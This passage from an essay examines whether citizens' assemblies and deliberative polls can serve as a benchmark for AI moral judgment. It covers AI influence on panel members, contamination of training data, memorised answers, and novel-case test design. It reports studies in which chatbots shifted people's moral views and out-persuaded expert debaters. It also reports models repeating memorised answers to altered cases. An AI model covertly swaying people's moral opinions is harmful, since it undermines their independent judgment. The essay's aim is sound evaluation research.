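Panel members have less reason to cheat than online workers who are paid by the task and want to finish quickly, and they can't easily use a chatbot to speak for them in a live conversation. But when an assembly meets over several weekends, its members go home in between and may still be troubled by what they have heard. Asking a chatbot about it would not feel like cheating. The risk is probably greatest with experts who judge cases alone at a screen, since their situation is closest to that of the online workers.

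### AI in the organisers' work

In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Anna Mowbray describes trying out AI-written briefings. Mowbray reports that ChatGPT wrote helpful summaries of the ethical and legal issues in assisted dying, but also cited nonexistent sources, tended to agree with the slant of the question, and left out case studies and personal testimony. Newer models may invent fewer sources.

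However, even a flawless AI-written briefing would spoil this test, because whoever writes the briefing decides which considerations the panel hears about first. If an AI's briefing on pain transfer gives four paragraphs to the exploitation of the poor and one sentence to the patients' relief, the panel may well agree with the AI's verdict. Using a different company's model to write the briefing would not help much, because the three commercial models in Machidon and colleagues' study gave similar reasons.

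#### The Habermas Machine

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind AI system that helps groups find common ground. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treats these predicted rankings as votes to select the winning drafts. The members rank the winning drafts themselves and write criticisms of the one they ranked highest. The system uses these criticisms to produce a revised set. The members rank the new drafts, then choose between the first winner and the winner of the revised set.

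In experiments, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided than they began. The system may therefore be a very good mediator, but a group that uses it is not an unaided panel. The AI writes the options and selects which ones members see, so it has a large part in the panel's conclusion. Recording members' private opinions afterwards would not remove the AI's influence, because those opinions also change during the process.

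An AI that drafts a group's statement can influence the group's conclusion, even if it uses only the members' own views and they are free to reject the draft. There are many ways to combine several opinions into one statement, and a group may accept any of several versions. Suppose that some members want to pay pain-transfer volunteers and others worry about the poor. "Pay, with safeguards" and "do not pay until safeguards exist" could both win wide support. If the AI drafts only the second and the group accepts it, the group's conclusion will match the verdict of an AI that opposes payment.

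In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who deal only with a machine are not deliberating, because they never have to face one another. He also warns that people who see the AI's statements as neutral may question them less. If so, an AI's slant would be more likely to go unnoticed than a human mediator's.

#### Stanford's automated moderator

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is a harder case. More than 30,000 people have used it since 2018, many of them in deliberative polls. Participants talk by video in groups of about 8 to 15, and software moderates instead of a person. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains the software in enough detail that readers can check each function for AI input.

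| Function | How it works | AI input? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Members join a visible queue and get 45 seconds each by default | No |
| Changing topic | Members vote to move on, or the time runs out | No |
| Abusive language | Software flags it and a human supervisor decides what to do | Very little |
| Prompts to quiet members | Some name the argument that AI tracking shows the group has discussed least | Yes |
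| Questions for the experts | Members write them, but AI may choose among them or write new ones | Yes |

The moderator software mostly keeps time and manages the queue of speakers, which doesn't count as AI input any more than a chairperson's stopwatch would. Its prompts do count, although people vetted the arguments beforehand and the software only chooses which one to mention. The questions for the experts matter more, because an AI that merges twenty groups' questions into five affects what every member hears in reply.

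Some evidence suggests that the platform does not greatly change what people end up thinking. Gelauff and colleagues, who built it, cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or to meet on the platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts on average in all three groups. The platform could still affect opinions on a particular question, but organisers can easily avoid this risk by replacing the prompts with their own text and having people choose the questions for the experts. With those two changes, the platform could host an unaided panel.

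### Views shaped before the panel meets

The strongest evidence that AI can change people's moral views comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They built two chatbots with GPT-4o, one arguing from deontology, the view that acts which break certain moral rules are wrong even when they do more good than harm, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

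In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with either the deontological or the utilitarian chatbot and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more alone. Right after the discussions, the deontological chatbot's group scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological thinking than the utilitarian chatbot's group, which scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian thinking. Two weeks later, the gaps were smaller but still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment had no control group.

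A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological thinking, and those who used the utilitarian one scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian thinking. Everyone then considered 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not argued for or against, including legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the increase in deontological thinking made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. A chatbot might therefore influence a panel member's views on pain transfer even if the member had never discussed the subject with it.

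These chatbots argued for a single moral theory through 20 dilemmas in a row, which ordinary chatbots do not do. The results therefore show how AI can affect moral views, but they don't measure the effect everyday use has had so far.

The experiment by Venerina and colleagues, with 165 participants, suggests that this kind of influence can be hard to detect. Participants answered both aloud and on their own written forms. Among those who had heard a unanimous human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people were going along with the group. Among those who had heard the supposed AI give its reasons, the figure was under 3%. A secret ballot can free people from pressure to conform, but it can't remove the influence of an AI whose views they have sincerely adopted.

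The conformity scores need more caution. The supposed AI moved people much less when it gave answers without reasons. But the paper defines its measure as the distance from the answers of people under no influence, and treats a small distance as a sign of conformity, though this seems to show the opposite.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion on a much larger scale, with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind about a British policy question. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate to charity.

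When the researchers contacted 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but people who use chatbots may have hundreds, and none of these experiments measured the effect of years of ordinary use.

The AI's advantage seemed to come from the number of factual claims it made, and people were poor at telling the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. This matters for panels because one member who arrives with a dozen claims from a chatbot can easily repeat them to nine people who have never used one.

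Even a small effect from earlier AI use could change the result if the panel is closely divided. Suppose 48 of 100 members would have opposed any fee for pain-transfer volunteers if chatbots didn't exist, and earlier AI use has persuaded four more to oppose it. The panel now opposes the fee by 52 to 48, and its majority matches the AI's verdict only because of that earlier use. If only 30 members would have opposed the fee without AI, persuading four more would not change the majority. A narrow majority that matches the AI's verdict is therefore weaker evidence than a wide one. The influence may also be hard to recognize as bias, because Hewitt and colleagues found that talking to AI models tended to shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation.

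### What organisers can do

Meeting in person is the simplest protection against members using AI during the discussion. Members can leave their phones in lockers, and everyone can see if somebody is typing. It costs more than meeting online, and it doesn't stop members from using AI in the evenings.

Organisers can ask members not to consult AI about the topic between sessions until they have voted, much as judges tell jurors not to research a case. The rule has to cover search engines too, because many now show an AI-written summary above the results. Organisers could help by giving members somewhere else to take their questions, such as a librarian who answers from human-written sources. They cannot enforce the rule in members' homes, but they can ask each member anonymously at the end whether they broke it. The resulting count would be a minimum, since some people will not admit it.

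The online studies suggest that such rules help, but not enough. Xu and Malkin tried asking participants not to use AI and blocking copying and pasting in surveys. These measures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the quality of the answers.

Organisers have the most control over their own work. They can write the briefings themselves, hire human facilitators and interpreters, and have people take the notes. They have less control over outside speakers. An economist, for example, may have asked a chatbot to draft her talk. Organisers can ask speakers to declare any AI use and leave plenty of time for live questions, which speakers have to answer from their own knowledge.

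To check for earlier AI influence, the organisers can give members an exposure questionnaire along with the first survey. It should ask how often members use chatbots, whether they ask chatbots for advice about right and wrong, and whether they have asked about the panel's topic. In an invented example, 60 of 100 members use chatbots often, and before the discussion 39 of them (65%) oppose a fee. Of the 40 who rarely use chatbots, 16 (40%) oppose it. The 55 to 45 majority against the fee depends on the frequent users, so if the AI opposes the fee too, there is reason to suspect that chatbots had already influenced members' views.

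Frequent users may be younger or better educated, and this, rather than their use of AI, could explain such a gap. The organisers can check by comparing members of similar age and education, but with 100 people the groups soon become too small to show much.

Finding no gap would not prove that AI had no influence, either. People who never use chatbots still talk to friends who do and read articles that AI helped to write. People may also misjudge how much AI has influenced them. Venerina and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that people underestimate how much ChatGPT's advice affects their moral decisions.

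Recruiting only people who have never used AI would make the panel unrepresentative of the public, and its members would still have been influenced by AI indirectly. Organisers can therefore estimate how much earlier AI use has shaped a panel's views, but they cannot remove its effects. Panels that met before chatbots became common avoid this problem, but an AI's training data may well include their results.

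## Moral cases the AI cannot have seen

An AI that has read a panel's conclusion can match it without judging the case. This is the worst form of contamination, which also includes having read the test case or a very similar one. Testers can avoid contamination by using novel cases, written so that neither the case nor an accepted answer to it was available when the developer trained the AI. Novel cases are hard to write because a case that is new in one respect can still be very old in another.

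### Three kinds of novelty

A case has new wording if its text does not appear in the AI's training data. It has a new outcome if nobody has published a human answer to it. It has a new moral structure if its considerations conflict in a way people have not already debated at length.

It is easy to reword a familiar moral case. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. If the trolley becomes a snowplough and the track becomes a ski slope, an AI that knows the usual answer to the original can give it again. It is also easy to find a case with a new outcome, by waiting for a decision that has not yet been made. If an assembly will vote next month on closing a particular library, an AI cannot have read the result, but it may have read about a hundred other library closures.

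The pain-transfer case has new wording, because the procedure does not exist, and a new outcome, because no panel has voted on it. But its structure is similar to that of a familiar question, whether hospitals may pay living kidney donors, which philosophers, doctors and economists have argued about for decades. In both cases a healthy person takes on a bodily burden to help a stranger, payment would attract more volunteers, and many of the extra volunteers would be poor. An AI could ignore the differences, such as that the pain stops after three days while a kidney does not grow back, and still give a respectable answer. In the invented example, its verdict was to cover expenses and lost wages but pay no fee, which is also the policy for living kidney donors in many countries.

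The case would go beyond the kidney debate if volunteers came out of the procedure with a lasting fondness for the patient whose pain they had carried. May a patient then ask the hospital to recruit her estranged son? Arguments about selling kidneys offer little help here, but there are old stories about love potions, so even this structure is not entirely new. Structural novelty is a matter of degree, and nobody can prove that a case has it. Organisers can ask people who know the literature to name the closest published case to each new one, then check whether the AI's verdict is just the usual answer to that published case.

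### How contamination produces false agreement

Suppose a panel votes against a fee, newspapers report the vote, and a developer adds those reports to an AI's training data. A year later, researchers ask the AI about the fee, and it also opposes the fee. The AI may be repeating the panel's conclusion, even though the panel had no contact with the AI. If the panel has not met yet, the AI cannot have read its conclusion, but there is still a risk that it has read about very similar cases.

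Contamination can make a useless AI look good. Suppose an AI has memorised a panel's answers to 10 of 20 yes-or-no cases and flips a coin for the rest. To match the panel on at least 15 cases, it needs only 5 of its 10 guesses to be right. The chance of that is about 62%, compared with 2% if it had flipped a coin for all 20.

AI verdicts on famous cases are the hardest to interpret. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models agreed perfectly on the easy scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning. Many of the scenarios were trolley problems or other textbook examples that all five models had almost certainly seen in training. The paper acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate memorised answers from reasoned ones.

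Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six models with ordinary people and philosophers in *Discerning What Matters*. On standard scenarios from earlier research, the models generally did better than ordinary people. On new scenarios, which buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than ordinary people. The models may have remembered the standard scenarios, but that may explain only part of the reversal, because the new scenarios were also harder. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, and their developers have since replaced both.

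### Asking the AI what it remembers

The simplest way to check whether the AI has seen a case is to ask it in a separate conversation. The organisers can give it the first half of the case and ask it to continue, or ask where the case comes from and what people decided. If the AI recites the second half, they should drop the case.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* took its dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. To screen out posts whose source the model could recognize, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon, then asked it three times whether the retelling seemed to come from that forum. They discarded every post that it identified even once, which left 7.2% of them.

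That is a strict filter, but it does not quite test whether a model has memorised the verdict. A model can recognise a typical forum quarrel without having memorised the community's verdict on it. It can also fail to name a source and still be biased towards the answer given there. Reciting a case is therefore strong evidence of contamination, but failing to recite it is only weak evidence that the case is clean.

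### Changing details that do not matter

Organisers can also change names, places and other surface details, as the researchers who simulated the Shin-Kori poll did by using a fictional name. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for generating such variants with a language model. In one version, the model changes exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day, and alters no more than 10% of the text. In another, it removes a single inessential sentence. A person should check the results, because details that seem irrelevant sometimes matter. For instance, moving the pain-transfer hospital to a poorer district changes who is likely to volunteer.

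Because medical exam questions have right answers, they show how much familiar text can help a model. The Decoder reports a study in which models lost significant accuracy when researchers slightly altered such questions without changing their logic. The newer reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost less.

A moral verdict that changes with the wording is harder to diagnose. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that o3-mini endorsed pushing him in 2% of replies to one prompt and 71% of replies to a differently worded one. For o3, the figures were 5% and 43%. Both models, since replaced, must have been trained on this dilemma many times, so memory of a case evidently does not guarantee a stable answer. A stable answer could still come from memory,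 because an AI that has learned the usual answer to a type of case can repeat it when the characters' names change.

An AI may also recognise the kind of test it is facing. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas about people of different genders and races. The prompt either stated the person's identity or made the model work it out from a logic puzzle. Hiding the identity in a puzzle raised the rate of switches to the option worse for that person by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but raised the rate of switches to the better option by only 0.9 points. The shift remained when the researchers counted only puzzles the models had solved, so failure to solve them does not explain it.

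The shift was small, the leading companies' models tended to show less of it, and three models shifted in the opposite direction. The experiment does not show whether the models had memorised these dilemmas. Still, it suggests a useful precaution for the pain-transfer case. The write-up could give the volunteers' wages and rents without calling them poor, so that the word cannot trigger a practised answer about exploitation.

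### Changing a detail that does matter

A more revealing check is to alter a case in a way that should change the verdict. If the AI still gives the original verdict, it has probably matched the text to something familiar.

Soffer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Mount Sinai, the New York health system whose medical school helped lead the work, describes two of the altered cases. One alters an old riddle in which a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers' version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

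The other case concerns religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version, the parents had agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Doctors who followed that advice would have gone to court against parents who had already agreed. An AI that answered this way could agree with every panel on the original case and still give useless advice on the altered one. These examples show that models can repeat the answer to the original case after the facts have changed, but not how often they do. Developers have also since replaced the models of mid-2025.

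Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made the same kind of change to 30 short moral statements from a set of 464 used in earlier research. They altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, to change each statement's meaning. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of the full set and GPT-3.5's. Schröder and colleagues suspected that this correlation depended on familiar wording. The table gives average ratings for four of their statements, where negative numbers mean immoral and positive numbers mean moral.

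| Original act | Altered act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Shuts the elevator on an elderly neighbour | ... on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Pays debts before buying things for themselves | ... before buying food for their children | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |
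| Breaks a wounded fighter's hand to get information | Takes his hand to get information | −2.30 to −1.16 | −3.94 to −2.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated shutting out a mosquito almost as harshly as shutting out a neighbour. Its rating did shift for the wounded fighter, slightly more than people's ratings did. It may also have reasonably taken "shave" for a typing error. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model and is now old, but Schröder and colleagues also found notable discrepancies in Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

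Newer evidence is more mixed. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of nearly identical phrases that differed only in whether the consequences affected other people or only the agent. When asked what each phrase was a matter of, the models gave more weight to moral words for the version affecting others in 84% of pairs. Their judgments separated the two versions less reliably. The models judged the version affecting others more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and question format, and less strongly in none. Models may therefore register a morally relevant change without always giving a different verdict.

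For the pain-transfer case, the organisers could add that the procedure only works on volunteers with above-average incomes. An AI might still reasonably oppose the fee, perhaps because it thinks nobody should sell their own suffering. But if it objects that payment would exploit the poor, it is reusing an argument about selling kidneys that doesn't fit this case.

### The *Nature* roadmap

The fullest plan for tests of this kind is *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, which Haas, Bridgers and Manzini published in *Nature* in February 2026 with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities. They distinguish performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from competence (giving those answers because of the considerations that matter). OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news account of the paper, compares performance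 without competence to a student who copies from a neighbour in an exam and may get every answer right without knowing the subject.

Haas and colleagues, quoted in UAB Reporter, say that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it. Competence matters even when a copied answer is right, because a model that relies on copying can fail when it has no answer to copy.

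Their proposal therefore includes adversarial tests to detect when a model is imitating. In one test, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child, a case that is rare in training data. The child would be the son's half-brother, which sounds like incest, but nobody has sex with a relative. If a model condemns the donation as incest, it may be reacting to words that usually appear in discussions of incest. Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides, refines the test by pairing two versions of the case. In one, the father insists on sleeping with his son's wife and keeping it secret from his son, and in the other, he donates through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent.

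The roadmap also calls for questions with interchangeable details, some morally relevant and some not. For example, a model should judge lying to a spouse as more acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if the lie is told on a Tuesday. The tests need both kinds of detail because a model that never changes its answer would pass every test of irrelevant details, and one that changes its answer after any edit would pass many tests of relevant ones.

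The roadmap describes tests to build and does not score any model. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

### Cases written after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when its developer stopped collecting text for its main training. If the organisers write a case after that date, neither the case nor a panel's answer to it can be in that text. They should also turn off web search, or the model can look the case up. They would also be wise to wait several months after the cutoff before writing cases, since developers go on adjusting models after that date and rarely list all the material they use.

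Writing original cases, as Mitsuyama and colleagues did, gives the same protection only if the writers keep the cases private until they have recorded the verdicts. Even a recent case can have a familiar structure. People who write new dilemmas have usually read the same philosophy the model was trained on, so they tend to reproduce familiar dilemmas, such as the kidney case, with the details changed.

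### Old panels or new ones

Whenever a human panel meets, either its members may have been influenced by AI or the model being checked may have been trained on its conclusions. Panels that met before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 were almost entirely free of chatbot influence, but many published their conclusions, which may be in current models' training data. A panel that meets now can reach a conclusion that no existing model was trained on, but its members have lived with AI for years. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) cites research suggesting that writing with AI makes people's expression more uniform, so a new panel may also begin with a narrower range of views than an old one.

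Old records that never went online could partly solve this problem. Many hospital ethics committees keep confidential notes of their cases, and a committee's decision from 2015 could be free of AI influence and absent from any model's training data. The hospital would have to remove anything that identified the patients and run the model on its own computers so that the notes did not leak. The medical facts and people's moral views may also have changed since 2015, so a disagreement between the model and the committee might only show that the committee's answer is out of date.

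Another option is to test an old model, trained before 2022, against a panel that met soon after its cutoff. The model could not have seen the panel's cases, and the panel would have deliberated without AI. But the result would apply to a model that hardly anyone uses, and its successors might do much better or worse.

Using several kinds of panel together is more promising, because each has a different weakness. In an invented example, an AI agrees with 90% of old published conclusions, 70% of old unpublished ones and 72% of new ones, on cases of similar difficulty. The drop from 90% to 70% suggests that contamination inflated the highest score. The similar scores of 70% and 72% suggest that living with AI has not moved the new panels much closer to the AI's verdicts. If the AI instead agreed with 70% of old unpublished conclusions and 90% of new ones, we might suspect that it had.

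### When a case is too strange

Stranger cases make the AI less likely to answer from memory, but people's judgments of them are less settled. Someone who is sure it is wrong to shut an elevator door on an elderly neighbour may have no firm view about the mosquito. In Schröder and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of people's ratings, a measure of their spread, rose from 1.78 for the neighbour to 2.22 for the mosquito. It was 1.65 for a man who stopped his wife from leaving home and 2.47 for a man who stopped her from leaving Earth.

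The raters in that study answered alone and probably quickly, and a panel with several days to talk might reach a more stable view. But it might also adopt whatever its most confident member said, since nobody has long experience with the question. If a panel's conclusion on a strange case is close to arbitrary, whether the AI matches it is little evidence about the AI's moral judgment. Organisers therefore cannot keep improving the test by inventing odder cases.

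They can instead use a set of cases that runs from familiar to strange. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) used trolley problems with five ordinary people on the track, then five lobsters and five sentient robots, along with counts of how people had voted. The AI may have seen those published votes, so the series is unsuitable here, but the pattern is easy to copy. A set about payment could start with selling a kidney, move to pain transfer from well-off volunteers, and end with volunteers who become fond of their patients.

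To find out where human judgment becomes unreliable, the organisers can give every case to two separate panels and see how often the panels agree. Here are invented results for two AIs on 60 yes-or-no cases.

| Cases | Two panels agree | AI A agrees with first panel | AI B agrees with first panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 familiar | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 altered | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 20 strange | 12 | 11 | 11 |

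The two AIs score about equally well on the familiar cases. The panels still mostly agree on the altered cases, but AI B does no better there than a coin flip, so its good score on the familiar ones probably came from memory. The strange cases are little help in judging either AI, because the panels hardly agree with each other. A test with only familiar cases or only strange ones would have missed the difference between the AIs.

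### Why a published case works only once

Once researchers publish a case and the panel's conclusion, both can enter the training data of any later model, which may memorise them. The case can still test models that finished training before publication, as long as they cannot search the web.

Researchers do not always allow for this. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sensibly avoids trolley and lifeboat problems because models have probably read about them. It uses the MoralChoice dilemmas instead, on the grounds that they are novel. They were novel when MoralChoice appeared in 2023, but a model trained in 2025 could have read them. The sperm-donation case is losing its novelty even faster. Within months of the roadmap's publication, it had appeared in *Nature* and in a university's news pages, and any essay a student posts about it makes it a little less novel.

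Organisers could keep their cases secret and reuse them, but then outsiders could not check whether the cases were fair or the briefing was balanced. The cases also might not stay secret, because a company that runs a model may store the prompts people send it. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set in full after the test and write a new one for the next generation of models. This is expensive, since every new set needs a new panel.

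## Citizens' panels as the comparison

A new panel is worth paying for only if its members' conclusion deserves more weight than their answers to a cheap opinion poll would.

### Two assemblies on moral questions

From 1983 until 2018, the Irish constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, so abortion was illegal in almost every case. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a citizens' assembly and gave it abortion as its first topic. A polling company picked 99 members at random to match the electorate in age, sex, social class and region, and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, chaired the meetings. Over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaigners and women who had faced the decision. They discussed what they heard in small groups, then voted in secret ballots.

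In those ballots, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional provision as it stood, and 64% voted that abortion should be lawful for any reason. That group split almost evenly between a 12-week limit and a 22-week limit. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the provision, and parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

The public's 66% in the referendum is best compared with the assembly's 87% vote, because the 64% vote answered a different question. The public therefore took the same side as the assembly by a smaller margin, which suggests that the members' views were not extremely unusual. The referendum doesn't show that the assembly was right about abortion, and it wasn't an independent check, since the assembly's votes had been in the news for a year.

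France held a similar convention on the end of life. Its 184 members, also drawn by lot, first met in December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT came out, and deliberated over nine weekends. By April 2023, about three-quarters had voted to allow some form of assisted dying under certain conditions. The National Assembly did not pass a bill until May 2025.

Both assemblies show that ordinary people can work through a hard moral question and reach a definite answer. Neither would be much use for testing a current AI, whose training data almost certainly includes the results.

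### Why the conclusion might deserve weight

Most people know little about most public questions, which is understandable. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, point out that someone with one opinion among millions has little reason to study tax policy. In a discussion group of a dozen, the same person has a real part in the outcome and has to explain their views to people who may disagree.

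Having to explain themselves seems to affect how people reason. Fishkin and colleagues draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning to reach a conclusion one already favours from reasoning to reach an accurate one. She found that people aim for accuracy when they expect to have to justify their judgments or expect them to affect someone's life. People feel less of this pressure in everyday conversation, because they mostly talk to others who share their opinions.

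A panel also brings together people who know different things. Flechtner follows the political theorist Hélène Landemore in holding that deliberation is valuable largely because it combines different perspectives. A group made up only of surgeons, for example, could discuss pain transfer at length without mentioning what it is like to need the fee.

These are reasons to think that a panel avoids some common causes of bad judgment, such as ignorance, inattention and hearing only one side, but not that it avoids a prejudice all its members share. Fishkin and colleagues note that some theorists recommend such panels because they expect them to find better answers. Fishkin and colleagues themselves argue that panels clarify what the public wants in a world full of misinformation. Anyone who treats a panel's conclusion as evidence of what is *right* needs a further argument, which the designers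 of the deliberative poll do not supply.

Researchers can at least check whether the members' conclusions fit their reasons. Political scientists developed the Deliberative Reason Index to do this. Before and after the discussion, members rate a few dozen statements about the topic (the considerations) and rank a handful of policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate one correlation between the two members' ratings and another between their rankings. Two people should agree on the policies about as much as they agree on the considerations. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

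Here is an invented example with the three-member panel on pain transfer.

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ann and Carla | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Ben and Carla disagree about nearly everything, but this barely lowers the index because their disagreement about the policies closely matches their disagreement about the considerations. Ann and Carla's disagreement lowers it more. They weigh the considerations somewhat alike but rank the policies differently, so at least one of them may not have connected the considerations to the policies.

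Across the 12 real assemblies in Flechtner's comparison, the index rose by about 0.10 on average between start and end, which modestly supports the idea that deliberation improves reasoning. But a panel of consistent bigots would score very well, because the index does not measure whether the considerations are good.

### America in One Room

The deliberative poll America in One Room shows the method at full scale. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts with opposing views. Before the event and again at the end, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times but received no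 briefing and took no part in the discussions.

On 26 of the 47 proposals, Democrats and Republicans started far apart. These are the average ratings for four of them.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 to 2.4 | 7.1 to 4.7 |
| Let people brought to the US illegally as children stay | 8.7 to 9.3 | 4.6 to 6.1 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3 to 2.4 | 7.9 to 5.3 |
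| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 to 7.9 | 3.5 to 3.0 |

The shifts on immigration were very large for a single weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The control group hardly changed, so news events are unlikely to explain the shifts.

Most of the change in opinion on immigration was among Republicans, which could reflect a slant in the briefing or the moderating. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing, and over 90% of participants in each party strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. The pattern was also different on climate policy, where Democrats became less keen on requiring zero-emission vehicles (6.9 to 6.1) while Republicans barely changed, and the parties ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal. The immigration materials could still have been slanted, though. If the briefing's writers shared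 that slant with an AI's training data, the AI's verdicts would agree more closely with the panel's, making the AI seem more reliable than it is.

The control group received neither the briefing nor the discussion, so it can't show which of them changed people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that separated the two and found little or no change among people who only received information. On that evidence, a panel that reads a balanced briefing without discussing it would give much the same answers as an ordinary opinion poll.

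### A recommendation or a distribution

A deliberative poll has several practical advantages over an assembly for comparison with an AI's verdict. Its questions are fixed in advance, so the organisers can put the same questionnaire to the AI before anyone meets. An assembly often works out its options while it meets. If the pain-transfer assembly comes up with a capped fee with a yearly limit in its fourth weekend, an AI verdict that the organisers sealed before the first weekend may not address that option. They could hold the assembly to a fixed list of options, but the freedom to add new ones is one of an assembly's main strengths.

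A deliberative poll also covers more questions. America in One Room dealt with 47 proposals in a weekend, whereas the Irish assembly spent five weekends on abortion. Participants in a poll never vote by show of hands and give their final answers in confidential questionnaires, which should reduce the pressure to go along with the group. Comparing those answers with a survey taken before the discussion shows which questions participants changed their minds on, and these are the most informative for testing an AI.

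The drawback is that participants discuss each proposal in less depth. If each of the five issues in Dallas had one small-group session and one session with experts, at 90 minutes each, participants had roughly 20 minutes per proposal. That may be enough to learn that a policy is more expensive than they thought, but it seems rather short for deciding whether poverty undermines consent.

Averages can also hide disagreement. An average rating of 5 might mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the panel gave 0 and half gave 10. An AI that calls the question finely balanced would match the average in both cases, but it would agree with nobody on the divided panel. Organisers should therefore keep every member's answer, whatever scoring rule they use.

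An assembly's recommendation probably better reflects what people think after real effort, but a poll's distribution is easier to compare. For moral cases, a sensible compromise would be to hold deliberative polls with far fewer questions, perhaps five or six in a weekend, and use several panels to cover the 20 or so cases the test needs.

### DeliberationBench

DeliberationBench is the largest study to compare AI with deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues used the polls to judge how AI conversations influence people. They took 65 proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three were part of the America in One Room series and covered taxes, benefits, climate and voting rules. Meta commissioned the fourth, which was about how chatbots should behave and supplied about half of the proposals.

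The 4,088 participants were Americans recruited online. Each rated the proposals on one topic, talked by text with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1), and rated the proposals again. The researchers assigned three-quarters of the participants to talk about their topic and the rest to talk about travel. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Conversations on the topic lasted 10 minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had one said it changed their views.

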